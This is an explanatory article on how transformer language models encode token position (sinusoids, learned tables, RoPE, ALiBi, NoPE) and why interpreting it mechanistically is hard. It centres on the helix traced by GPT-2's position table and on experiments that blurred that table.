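# Why positional embeddings resist mechanistic interpretation in transformer language models

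## How position enters a transformer and what an explanation must show

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The design dropped recurrence, which processes a sentence one word at a time, and let every word draw on every other word at once. This made training much faster, but a network that takes in all its words together has no built-in record of their order. Designers therefore supply the order separately, and any method of doing so is called a positional encoding.

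Mechanistic interpretation is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. For position, this means explaining how a trained model stores positional information and what it does with it. Researchers understand parts of this in detail, but nobody has a complete explanation, even for small, much-studied models.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each. The token "dog" gets the same vector wherever it appears in the text. This vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two blocks: an attention block that moves information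 between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block that works on each token separately. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Because every block adds its output to the stream, the final scores can be written as a sum with one term for each component, and much of interpretability research relies on this.

Modern models normalise the stream before each block uses it. The standard operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Some models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, a large component of the stream shrinks all the others, including those that carry position.

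An attention block consists of several heads working side by side. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of token i meets the key of token j in a dot product, the attention score:

score(i, j) = qᵢᵀkⱼ / √d

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream of token i. Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. This makes the later tokens' weights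 zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

A single attention head with no causal mask and no positional encoding gives "bites" the same output vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Suppose the query of "bites" scores 1 against "dog", 0 against itself and 2 against "man". The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The scores depend only on the three token vectors, which are the same in both sentences, so the weights are the same too. The output is a weighted sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. The same reasoning applies to "dog" and "man", so the next layer starts from the same three vectors, the argument repeats, and the model cannot distinguish the two sentences.

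Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give the general form of this property, called permutation equivariance. If X is the matrix of token vectors, P a matrix that reorders its rows, and T the whole network, then T(PX) = P T(X). Shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves this for a network of any depth by induction over the layers, and calls the result the necessity of positional encoding. That name is too strong for text-generating models, because the proof assumes attention without a mask.

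With the mask in place, "bites" in the first sentence attends only to "dog" and itself, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In the second, it attends to "man" and itself, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the two outputs differ. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is not permutation-equivariant, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites that result to explain how a working language model can be trained without positional encodings. However, a single masked layer cannot distinguish every word order. The last token attends to everything before it, so one layer gives "bites" the same output in "dog man bites" as in "man dog bites". A second layer can separate the two because the first layer's output vectors for "dog" and "man" depend on which of them could attend to the other.

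### The main encodings

Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed vector to each token vector at the bottom of the network. For position pos, with the d coordinates of the stream grouped in pairs numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the vector has the entries

p(pos, 2k) = sin(pos / 10000^(2k/d))

p(pos, 2k+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2k/d))

Each sine-cosine pair in the encoding behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round once in about 6 tokens and the slowest once in about 63,000. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because moving n tokens along the text turns each hand by its own fixed angle, so the encoding of position pos + n is a linear function of the encoding of pos. They hoped this would make it easy for a model to learn to attend by distance. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results.

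OpenAI used a learned table of position vectors in GPT-2. Token i enters the network as tᵢ + pᵢ, where tᵢ is the token's vector and pᵢ is row i of the table. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, all set by training. Nothing in the design makes row 6 resemble row 5, so any regularity in the table, such as the helix that GPT-2's rows trace, comes from training.

Knowing the formula for a positional encoding does not tell us what the model does with it. The sinusoid formula gives a value at every position, including those beyond the training length, where a learned table has no row. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) reports that when a sinusoidal model trained on passages of 512 tokens was given longer ones, its predictions improved for only about 20 extra tokens and began to get worse after 50. The formula was still valid at those positions,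 but the model had learned something that held only in the range it had seen.

Other encodings leave the token vectors alone and act on the attention score. Google's T5 model adds a learned number for each distance:

score(i, j) = qᵢᵀkⱼ / √d + b(j − i)

All distances beyond a cutoff share one value of b. Press and colleagues' ALiBi replaces the learned numbers with a linear penalty. It subtracts m(i − j) from the score, where the slope m differs from head to head and stays fixed throughout training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, so some heads are limited to nearby tokens while others can attend to distant ones. At a distance of 100 tokens, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 50, which leaves the token almost no attention weight. The head with the shallowest slope subtracts 0.39, which multiplies the token's weight relative to the current token's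 by about 0.68.

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, brings back the clock hands but applies them to queries and keys in every layer. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns pair k, now counting from 1, by an angle of gₖ radians for every step of position. The speeds are gₖ = θ^(−2(k−1)/d), where d is the length of the query and θ is a constant, 10,000 in the original version and 500,000 in Meta's Llama 3. If R is the matrix that turns all pairs by one step, the score (without its scaling factor) becomes

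score(i, j) = (Rⁱqᵢ)ᵀ(Rʲkⱼ) = qᵢᵀR^(j−i)kⱼ

The second equality holds because turning back by i steps and forward by j steps amounts to turning by j − i, so position affects the score only through distance. For a single pair in which query and key both equal (1, 0), the score is the cosine of g(j − i). On the fastest pair, where g = 1, it falls from 1 at distance zero to 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99 at the next three distances, and is back at 0.96 by distance six. The slowest pair hardly rotates over a page of text. RoPE gives each head a range of speeds, but the formula does not determine which ones the head will use. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) observes that the specific reasons RoPE helps remain poorly understood despite its popularity.

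NoPE, short for no positional encoding, leaves the score as a plain dot product and relies on the causal mask.

A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street explained in a blog post why the list is short. Suppose that an encoding transforms queries and keys linearly, depends only on the distance between them, and varies continuously. Then a shift by s followed by a shift by t must equal a shift by s + t, and the only matrices that behave this way have the form e^(sG) for some fixed matrix G. If G is zero, the result is NoPE. Negative real eigenvalues of G give exponential decay with distance, and imaginary ones give the rotations of RoPE. ALiBi is an unusual case in which G cannot be diagonalised and the queries and keys have extra coordinates. The scheme does not cover position tables, which depend on absolute position, or T5's freely learned biases.

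For interpretability, position encodings differ most in where they add position information. A position table adds its rows to the residual stream, so queries, keys and values all receive it. T5's biases, ALiBi and RoPE affect only the comparison of queries with keys. Press and colleagues note that in the rotary method the values carry no position information, so the layer's output contains none explicitly. Position still affects that output because it helps set the attention weights. With these three methods, however, the residual stream has no vector pᵢ to search for, and any positional signal found there was computed by the model.

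### Four terms in one attention score

With a position table one can at least write down how position and content meet. Combine the query matrix, the key matrix and the scaling factor into a single matrix A. The score in the first layer is then

(tᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀA(tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢᵀAtⱼ + tᵢᵀApⱼ + pᵢᵀAtⱼ + pᵢᵀApⱼ

The token-token term depends only on content, so a verb can attend to nouns wherever they are. The token-position term lets a particular word attend to a particular position, such as the start of the text, whatever word is there. The position-token term lets a particular position attend to certain words, so the token at position 40 can attend to commas because of where it is, whatever word it is. The position-position term depends only on the two positions, so the token at position 40 can attend to the one at position 39 regardless of either word.

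Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, computed all four terms for a batch of sentences in BERT, a 2018 Google model that has a position table and no causal mask. The two mixed terms, which pair a word with a position, looked uniform across positions, which suggests that BERT made little use of them. Ke and colleagues then trained a version without the mixed terms and with separate matrices for words and positions. Its average score on the GLUE set of language tests was 84.47, compared with 82.96 for BERT. The gain can't be confidently attributed to these changes alone, because the new model also gave special treatment to the marker that opens every BERT input. More than half of the gain came from a single test, of grammatical acceptability. BERT may also be an unusual case. Its training inputs joined sentences at random, as Ke and colleagues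 point out, so a given word could appear almost anywhere and had little reason to be associated with a particular position.

The expansion is also not exact, because the head's input in GPT-2 is a LayerNorm of tᵢ + pᵢ, and the divisor depends on both parts together. Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm becomes a simple affine map (a matrix plus an offset) if one treats the standard deviation as a constant. On that assumption the four terms remain, and the offsets add others. The softmax also complicates interpretation because it turns the sum of terms in the score into a product of factors in the attention weight. The same positional term can therefore matter a great deal when the other scores are close and hardly at all when one token dominates.

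After the first layer, the residual stream is no longer a simple sum of content and position terms. The stream at token i now includes the outputs of the first layer's attention heads, each a weighted sum whose weights depend on both content and position. The feed-forward block then applies a nonlinear function to this mixture. One can still look for the positional part of the vector at layer 6, but finding it requires a method of separation because it no longer follows from algebra.

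RoPE has no separate positional term to isolate. Its attention score is qᵢᵀR^(j−i)kⱼ, where R^(j−i) is a rotation set by the distance between the two tokens. Position therefore multiplies content, and the effect of distance on the score depends on what the query and key contain.

### What released models use now

RoPE became the usual choice in open models, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, but some developers have since begun to remove it from part of the network. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes this trend in hybrid models, which alternate full attention with cheaper layers that either see only a window of recent tokens or carry a running summary forward. According to the paper, the full-attention layers in these models have moved from RoPE to p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated, and most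 recently to NoPE. The paper's main example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a running-summary design, and 24 use a compressed form of full attention. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, write that K3 has no explicit position encoding anywhere and gets position implicitly from the recurrence in the 69 layers. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka writes that K3 is the first frontier-level model of this kind, as far as Raschka knows, and that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 layers but replaces the other 24 with a sparse form of attention. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention. Developers of closed models mostly do not disclose what they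 use.

What interpretability researchers have to explain has therefore kept changing. GPT-2's table is the easiest of these objects to inspect, but it belongs to a design that most developers no longer use, and a model like K3 has no positional object to inspect. Dawes and colleagues say that how and why the hybrid approach works is "not well-understood", and they offer their own explanation.

### Four questions for any account of position

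Ferrando and colleagues divide the study of inner workings into two tasks. The first is locating the inputs or components responsible for a prediction, and the second is decoding what the internal vectors represent and how the network uses that information. For position, these tasks and the added question of origins give four things that a full account would have to show.

- **Representation.** What does the model hold: the index of the token, its distance from another token, a rough sense of early and late, or something else? And in which directions of the vector does it hold it?
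- **Writing.** Which component puts it there? It could be a table, an attention head, a feed-forward block, or the mask acting through several layers.
- **Reading.** How do later components pick it up, and does the model's behaviour change in the predicted way when someone alters it?
- **Origin.** Why does training arrive at this form, when others might have served as well?

A hand-built example shows what answers would look like. Suppose one head in a model with sinusoidal embeddings should always attend to the previous token. The product pᵢᵀpⱼ is a sum of cosines of the distance i − j, one for each clock hand, and it is largest when i = j. Let S be the matrix that turns every hand forward by one step, so that Spⱼ = pⱼ₊₁. If the head's matrix A is a large multiple of S, its position-position term is proportional to pᵢᵀpⱼ₊₁, which peaks at j = i − 1. If the terms that involve tokens stay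 small, the softmax then puts almost all the weight on the previous token. In this example, the representation is a set of angles, which the fixed encoding writes and the head reads by rotating them one step.

This shows that a transformer could work this way. It is no evidence that any trained model does, and it doesn't explain how such a mechanism would arise. Theoretical results about position often establish only that suitable weights exist.

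Observations of trained models also leave gaps. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict a token's position from its internal vector. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the language model may never use it. Attention weights can show that a head attends to the previous token without showing how the head finds it, which might be through the positional encoding, a trace of the mask, or some regularity in the words. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to something inside the running model, gives better evidence of which information the model uses. However, the result depends on what replaces the original vector, because a vector unlike any that occurred in training can disrupt far more than the model's use of positional information.

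No account answers all four questions for a full language model, although position should be a favourable case for all these methods. Experimenters know the index of every token without needing human labels. They can also change the positional information while leaving every word unchanged, by shifting a text along, feeding in another row of the table or switching off a rotation. No such clean intervention exists for irony or the concept of a legal contract. In the smallest GPT-2, all explicit information about position enters through a single matrix of fewer than 800,000 numbers. Researchers have had some success. For example, Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token and could explain how RoPE makes this possible.

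The architecture alone explains some of the difficulty. Position information enters a transformer in more than one way, so a model that loses its position embedding table can still infer position through the causal mask. Content and position are combined in the residual stream from the first layer or, with RoPE, in the query-key dot product. The positions that matter in language are also often not token indices. A model may need to identify the third word in a sentence or the last item in a list, and no positional encoding supplies that information. It is less clear whether all this makes position especially hard to interpret. Nobody has a complete account of how a full language model handles any other basic property of text either, and the gap may simply be easier to see for position because the right answer is known in advance.

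## The shape of learned position tables

Researchers can study a position table without running its model. The best-known finding is that the rows of the table in the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, lie along a helix. Later work has confirmed the shape in GPT-2 but hasn't settled why it arises, and the tables of other models often look different.

### The GPT-2 helix

In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the position table of the smallest GPT-2. PCA finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Three directions captured about 90% of the variance, and when plotted in those three dimensions, the rows formed a helix with the early positions at one end and the late ones at the other. A person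 designing this table might instead use one of its 768 coordinates as a counter, running from 0 to 1,023, and leave the rest for the meaning of the token, in which case the rows would lie on a straight line.

PCA produces waves whenever the similarity between two rows depends only on how far apart they are. The main components are then approximate sines and cosines, and plotting them against each other gives loops. But GPT-2's waves also appear without PCA. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, had already measured the cosine similarity between rows directly and found that it rose and fell periodically with distance. A helix explains this, because rows one full turn apart point in more similar directions than rows half a turn apart.

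Yedidia made the same plot for nine models, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford researchers. All gave a clear helix except GPT-2 XL, the largest of the OpenAI models, whose rows resembled one only loosely. The Stanford helices were shakier and had more turns, and three dimensions captured less of their variance. Yedidia could explain neither difference. A helix also occurs in a much smaller model, with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, described in the blog post *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, later found the helical pattern in GPT-2's middle layers. It was visible in every pairing of the top six components, so it extends beyond three dimensions.

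In OpenAI's models, the earliest rows are more widely spaced than the rest and lie partly outside the three-dimensional space that the others share. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 rows, the frayed start of the helix disappeared and three dimensions captured substantially more of the variance. Removing the same rows made little difference to the Stanford models.

The rows for positions 0 and 1023 lie off the curve. Row 0 appears to have a special function. Many heads in GPT-2 give the first token a large share of their attention whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) links this to the query bias, a constant vector that each head adds to every query. In layers 4 to 11, the first position's key points in much the same direction as this bias, while other positions' keys point away from it. The bias therefore raises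 the first position's score for every query.

The last row may be odd because the model uses it less. No later token can attend to position 1023, and the post on the two-layer model suggests that its vector may therefore matter less. If the training code also skipped the prediction at that position, because the block of text contained no next token, the row would have received no training signal and stayed near its small random starting values. The row is close to the centre of the plot in the two-layer model, which fits this explanation, but it is a guess that OpenAI's code worked this way.

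### What a helix makes easy

An idealised helix has the formula

p(i) = (r cos wi, r sin wi, ci)

where r is the radius, w the angle per position and c the rise per position. Moving k places along gives

p(i + k) = R p(i) + (0, 0, ck)

Here R rotates the first two coordinates by an angle of wk and leaves the third alone. Neither R nor the added vector depends on i, so "k places further on" is the same operation everywhere in the text. The dot product of two rows is

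p(i)·p(j) = r² cos w(i − j) + c² ij

The cosine depends only on the distance between the tokens. The other term depends on their absolute positions, so two late tokens get a larger product than two early ones the same distance apart.

Suppose a head reads only the circular part and rotates its queries back by k steps. Its positional score is then Mr² cos w(i − j − k), where M is the strength of its weights. For every i, this peaks at j = i − k and again one full turn earlier. A query bias along the axis of the helix, the third coordinate, can break the tie by adding a term mj to the score, for some constant m, which favours later tokens. This has the same effect as ALiBi's penalty, because mj and −m(i − j) differ by mi, which is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax.

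Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found both kinds of term in GPT-2's weights. They expanded the first layer's attention score into six parts, four from the combinations of content and position and two from the query bias, and kept LayerNorm's divisor in the calculation. In the two heads they show, the part that combines the bias with position rises with j over most of the range, while the position-position part oscillates. The sum of these two parts favours nearby tokens, and the softmax suppresses nearly all of the oscillation.

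A slow helix still makes it hard for a head to pick out one exact neighbour. If the helix makes three turns over 1,024 positions and a head's score peaks at the previous token, that token outscores the positions on either side by only 0.00017 Mr², because the cosine is nearly flat around its peak. A gap of 1 would require Mr² to be about 5,900. The head would therefore need very large weights, faster waves from outside the three main dimensions, or another source of information about order.

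### Keeping position apart from content

GPT-2 adds each position vector to a token vector, which could make it hard to recover either. Training has largely avoided this problem by keeping the two kinds of vector nearly perpendicular. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between them, which came from a glitch token, an anomalous vocabulary entry. Yedidia also plotted the token vectors and found them concentrated outside the three dimensions of the helix.

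About 30 directions capture most of the table, mainly ones in which token vectors vary little. The strongest of them use only about 40 of the 768 coordinates. Adding position vectors to token vectors therefore works much as if GPT-2 stored position and content side by side. The separation is imperfect because, for unclear reasons, token vectors have a non-zero average in many of the coordinates that position uses. The first layer's weights also fit this division, since its query and key matrices respond strongly to the main positional directions while its feed-forward block is largely insensitive to them.

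Right angles also help with LayerNorm, whose divisor depends on token and position together. When the token vector t and the position row p are perpendicular, their sum has length √(|t|² + |p|²). If every row of the table has the same length, this depends only on the token. For example, a token vector of length 3 and a row of length 4 give a sum of length 5 at any position. If the rows grew to length 8 later in the text, the sum would have length 8.5, and LayerNorm would scale the same token vector to less than 60% of its earlier size. Gibson measured the rows of the small, medium and large GPT-2 models and found that their lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions.

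The idealised helix needs a correction because its rows have squared length r² + c²i², which keeps growing with i. Even with the origin halfway along the axis, the rows at the two ends are longer than those in the middle. The lengths stay steady only if the rise is small compared with the radius or the coil narrows towards its ends, like a line wound around a globe.

### Tables in other models

Wang and Chen tested whether a linear formula could recover position from the rows of three trained tables and from the original sinusoids. They also tested whether a linear classifier could determine which of two rows came first. They cut GPT-2's table to 512 rows to match the others.

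| Table | Average error, in positions | Pairs put in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |

BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture, have no causal mask and learn by filling in hidden words. Wang and Chen suggest that such models can often rely on nearby words on either side, so they need exact positions less. BERT's training schedule also affected its position table. Its designers used texts of 128 tokens for 90% of the training steps, according to *positional encoding visualization* (2022). The table's later rows are noisier, and Wang and Chen found a visible break at position 128. A simplified RoBERTa that they trained had a similar table without the break.

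A position table can be ordered and still have a high error in the linear test. For example, points on a circle can identify every position uniquely, even though their coordinates don't rise steadily with position along any straight line. *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) found much order of this kind in four versions of BERT and eight of ALBERT, a more compact relative. Half the variance of each position table was in 4 to 10 components, compared with 27 to 238 for the models' word vectors. The leading components of the ALBERT tables came in pairs of similar frequency, like the sine and cosine of one rotation. In one ALBERT model, the main rotations completed 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions.

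A single slow helix barely separates neighbouring positions because the cosine is nearly flat at its peak, but combining several rotation speeds gets around this. At one turn per 512 positions, a step of one token lowers the cosine from 1 by less than 0.0001. At 49 turns per 512 positions, the same step lowers it by 0.175, over 2,000 times as much. The slow rotation can show roughly where a token is, and the fast one can separate it from its neighbours, as with the clock hands of the sinusoidal encoding.

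Wennberg and Henter also found outliers at the first and last positions, but they give a reason other than the attention sink. BERT-type inputs always begin with the same marker, and the model receives only the sum of that marker's vector and row 0. Adding any vector to the row and subtracting it from the marker's vector would not change the input, so training leaves the row largely arbitrary.

Learned position tables can also lack low-frequency structure. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares two newer BERT-style models. In the one that keeps position in a separate 48-dimensional space, two slowly varying components account for 94.1% of the table's variance. In the ordinary baseline, the top two components account for 23.4% and vary rapidly from one position to the next.

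Models that generate text also vary. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared the similarity between rows in several model families. They found strong oscillations in GPT-2 at every size, which suggests that GPT-2 XL's table is periodic even though its three-dimensional plot is not a clean helix. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the two smaller models showed periodicity, but in the 6.7-billion-parameter model similarity came closer to a simple decline with distance. Size alone can't explain the change, because among the OPT models, which were trained on general text, the 350-million-parameter model resembled GPT-2, while the smaller model and the larger ones lacked the periodic structure. CodeParrot, which copies GPT-2's design but was trained on Python code, also had oscillations. Because the peaks fall at different distances in different models, Luo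 and Love doubt that they reflect the hierarchical structure of text, and they leave open whether the oscillations are useful or an artefact.

### Proposed reasons for the helix

Readers of Yedidia's post soon offered explanations, including that the model needs a uniform way to look back k tokens. Common phrases depend on the order of neighbouring words wherever they occur, and Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) likewise hold in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* that relative position is what matters in natural language. If so, a table of absolute positions would have to take a shape in which equal distances look alike.

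The rows of a position table must curve for a head's positional score to peak partway through the visible text. If the rows lay on a straight line, with p(j) = cju for some fixed direction u, each step would add the same vector and, leaving LayerNorm aside, any head's positional score would be a linear function of j. Such a function reaches its maximum at one end of the visible text, so the head could favour the newest token or the oldest but never the third one back.

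There is some evidence that attention heads treat equal distances alike. The blog post *positional kernels of attention heads* reports that, in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the pattern of attention due to position shifts along with the attending token. One head favours nearby tokens, another's attention declines slowly with distance, and another spreads its attention almost evenly. This doesn't establish that the helix arose to make heads treat equal distances alike.

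A model doesn't need a helix to measure distance, either. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* gives a toy construction that works for any smooth curve that doesn't come close to crossing itself. It places markers along the curve, each with a pair of neurons. The curve is almost straight near a marker, so projecting the difference between two nearby points onto the curve's local direction gives their distance. Longer curves need more markers, and noise can cause errors at the boundary between one marker's range and the next. A helix would be more efficient because the same rotation works at every position, but training could have found another solution.

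LayerNorm is a second possible cause of the bending. If the rows lay on a straight line through the origin, dividing each by its length would make all positions on the same side of the origin identical. Adding a token vector keeps them from becoming identical, but the divisor then changes with position. Rows of equal length avoid this problem. They lie on a sphere, which a straight line meets in at most two points, so more than a thousand different rows can't all lie on a straight line. Gibson's measurements are consistent with the idea but don't show that LayerNorm caused the bending. This explanation also doesn't account for the helix specifically, since many curves on a sphere are not helices.

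The remaining proposal is that training favours small parameters. If 1,024 points are spaced so that neighbours are one unit apart, a straight line centred on the origin reaches 512 units out. A circle needs a radius of only 163, and a tightly wound coil of three turns about 54. Curling up therefore keeps neighbouring positions distinct with shorter vectors. The reader who suggested this asked whether GPT-2's training penalised large parameters at all, and nobody in the discussion answered. Such a penalty would also apply to every row, so it does not by itself explain why the early rows are longer. The post on the two-layer model reports the same initial fall in length and offers only a tentative guess that the training procedure is responsible.

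All three pressures could act together. Separating their effects would require training otherwise identical models with and without LayerNorm, a penalty on large weights or ordinary word order. Luo and Love compared word orders, using models with the smallest GPT-2's architecture trained on neuroscience articles in normal, reversed or permuted order. In all three cases, similarity between rows declined weakly up to about 450 tokens, then dipped below zero and returned to it. The decline therefore doesn't require normal word order, but none of these models had GPT-2's regular oscillations, so the experiment doesn't show what produces the helix.

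### From shape to use

A model could benefit from a regular table without using it in the way its shape suggests. Wang and Chen gave small new classifiers different starting tables. Average accuracy over six tasks was 78.0% with random rows, 78.7% with BERT's, 79.7% with GPT-2's and 79.8% with sinusoids. These results show that another network can benefit from GPT-2's table, but not what GPT-2 itself does with the helix.

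Wennberg and Henter acknowledge that they studied only the input vectors, not how the shapes they found affect attention. Kamoda and colleagues came closer to studying that effect by comparing the positional attention they had calculated from the weights with real attention on web text. In the first layer, the two patterns were similar for head 7 but differed for head 1, so the positional terms alone did not predict where head 1 attends. Later layers are even harder to predict because their inputs already contain the output of earlier ones.

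Models with RoPE have no learned position table to analyze. One reader of Yedidia's post plotted what seemed to be the position tables of Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M, but someone replied that these models have none. Ning and colleagues found a pattern across positions in the internal vectors of LLaMa, a RoPE model, with a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. They could not tell whether the pattern came from RoPE's rotations or from attention averaging over more tokens as a text goes on.

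## What happens when position information is altered in GPT-2

GPT-2 copies text using previous-token heads, which are attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Suppose "ninja turtle" appeared earlier and the current token is "ninja" again. A previous-token head has already added a record of the first "ninja" to the residual stream at "turtle". An induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "turtle" and makes "turtle" more likely to come next. In the usual account, set out in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), a previous-token head finds its target by matching each position vector pₜ to the one before it, pₜ₋₁.

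If GPT-2 works this way, blurring its position table should disable its previous-token heads. Yedidia tried this on the smallest GPT-2 in August 2023 and found it made little difference.

### Averaging neighbouring rows

Yedidia replaced each group of five rows in GPT-2's positional embedding matrix with their average, so that five consecutive tokens received the same position vector, then did the same with groups of 10 and 20. GPT-2's output hardly changed, and its performance began to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100. One test prompt contained several requests to repeat a string, each with the correct reply, and ended with a request to repeat "apple orange". GPT-2 gave "apple" or a close variant over 99% probability as the next word. When Yedidia swapped the two words, GPT-2 predicted "orange" just as strongly. In groups of 10, neighbouring tokens usually share a position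 vector, so GPT-2 must have another source of information about their order.

The main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also kept their attention patterns. (L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4, counting both from zero.) Yedidia later posted plots for all 144 heads and, after a quick look, singled out L0H4 and L0H7 as heads for which averaging mattered. Kamoda and colleagues use the same two heads to illustrate how GPT-2 rejoins words that its tokenizer has split. In L0H4, for example, the token "tarian" has its highest content score with "Liber". Such heads may need the table's fine detail to find the other half of a word.

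### A second helix

The causal mask is another possible source of information about token order. To test whether L4H11 depends on information that earlier layers carry forward from previous tokens, Yedidia left the positional embedding table intact and set the attention weight on the previous token to zero at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, so L4H11 needs something from earlier attention to the previous token. The test can't identify which heads supply it because the intervention covered every head in those four layers.

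Yedidia then looked for positional information in the residual stream. He fed GPT-2 the word "hello" repeated 1,024 times, recorded the stream at a given layer, and subtracted its mean over all positions. The remainder reflects position, because only position varies in this text. Other repeated words gave almost the same vectors. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* similarly finds that the positional part of first-layer attention keeps its overall character regardless of the current token.

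By layer 2, these vectors form a different helix from the one in the original table. The two helices lie in nearly the same three-dimensional space, with angles of only 8, 9 and 10 degrees between their main directions, but their points are in different places. A researcher who searched layer 2 for the table's rows would therefore misread that layer.

Yedidia's explanation is that some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the text so far. Such a head writes a transformed average of the position rows it can see. If the rows lie on a circle, p(t) = r(cos wt, sin wt), their average up to position t is approximately

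r/(wt) · (sin wt, 1 − cos wt)

This curve stays in the same plane but spirals towards the centre. If the rows also rise by c per position, the average rises by c/2, which turns the spiral into a narrowing coil.

The same calculation shows how information about order can remain after the table is blurred. Suppose the rows for the first 100 tokens average to a, and the next ten tokens share one row g. After m of those ten, the running average is (100a + mg)/(100 + m). This average changes with every token, even though the table gives all ten the same vector.

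Real heads don't attend quite evenly, and feed-forward blocks also alter the stream, so the coil only roughly models what GPT-2 writes to it. Yedidia didn't establish which heads are responsible. A reader of the post suggested L1H4, which seemed to spread its attention fairly evenly. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a more systematic way to search. The method predicts each head's output from its average attention between pairs of vocabulary items and measures how far the real output departs from the prediction. The heads with the largest departures include positional heads and known copying heads. A large departure makes a head a candidate, but testing it would still require removing the head and checking whether the second helix changes.

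### Aiming along the tangent

In Yedidia's plots of L2H2's attention scores before masking, the scores near the current token keep rising with position, even into the future tokens that the mask will hide, except for a dip at the current token itself. L2H2 therefore does not seem to use the helix in the obvious way, which would be to point the query at the position the head should attend to.

A circle that takes 500 tokens to go round shows why this helps. Each step is an angle of w = 2π/500, or about 0.0126 radians. A query that points straight at position i gives position j the score

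r² cos w(j − i)

Position i then beats its neighbour by only r²(1 − cos w), or about 0.00008r². A query along the tangent at i, with the coordinates r(−sin wi, cos wi), gives instead

r² sin w(j − i)

The sine is steepest where the cosine is flattest. One step now changes the score by about 0.0126r², some 160 times as much.

The softmax gives one token three times the weight of another when their scores differ by 1.1. If M is the strength of the head's weights, producing that difference requires Mr² to be about 87 for a query along the tangent and about 13,900 for a query that points at the target. Yedidia argues that GPT-2 needs this extra margin because token vectors and other material leak into the positional directions and would obscure small differences.

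Pointing along the tangent means pointing a quarter turn ahead, toward the token 125 positions later. The mask blocks that token and all other future ones, so the current token has the highest score among those nearby. The head then lowers the score of any token that resembles the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. When a word occurs twice in a row, the previous token also resembles the current one, so its score falls too and the head tends not to attend to it.

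The circle alone would fail in a long text because the sine becomes positive again for tokens 250 to 500 places back. A token 375 places back would score r², far above the previous token. An extra term that grows by about 0.003r² per token would fix this. The helix's rise could supply this term, and Kamoda and colleagues found a comparable rising term in GPT-2's first layer. Nobody seems to have checked whether L2H2 has such a term.

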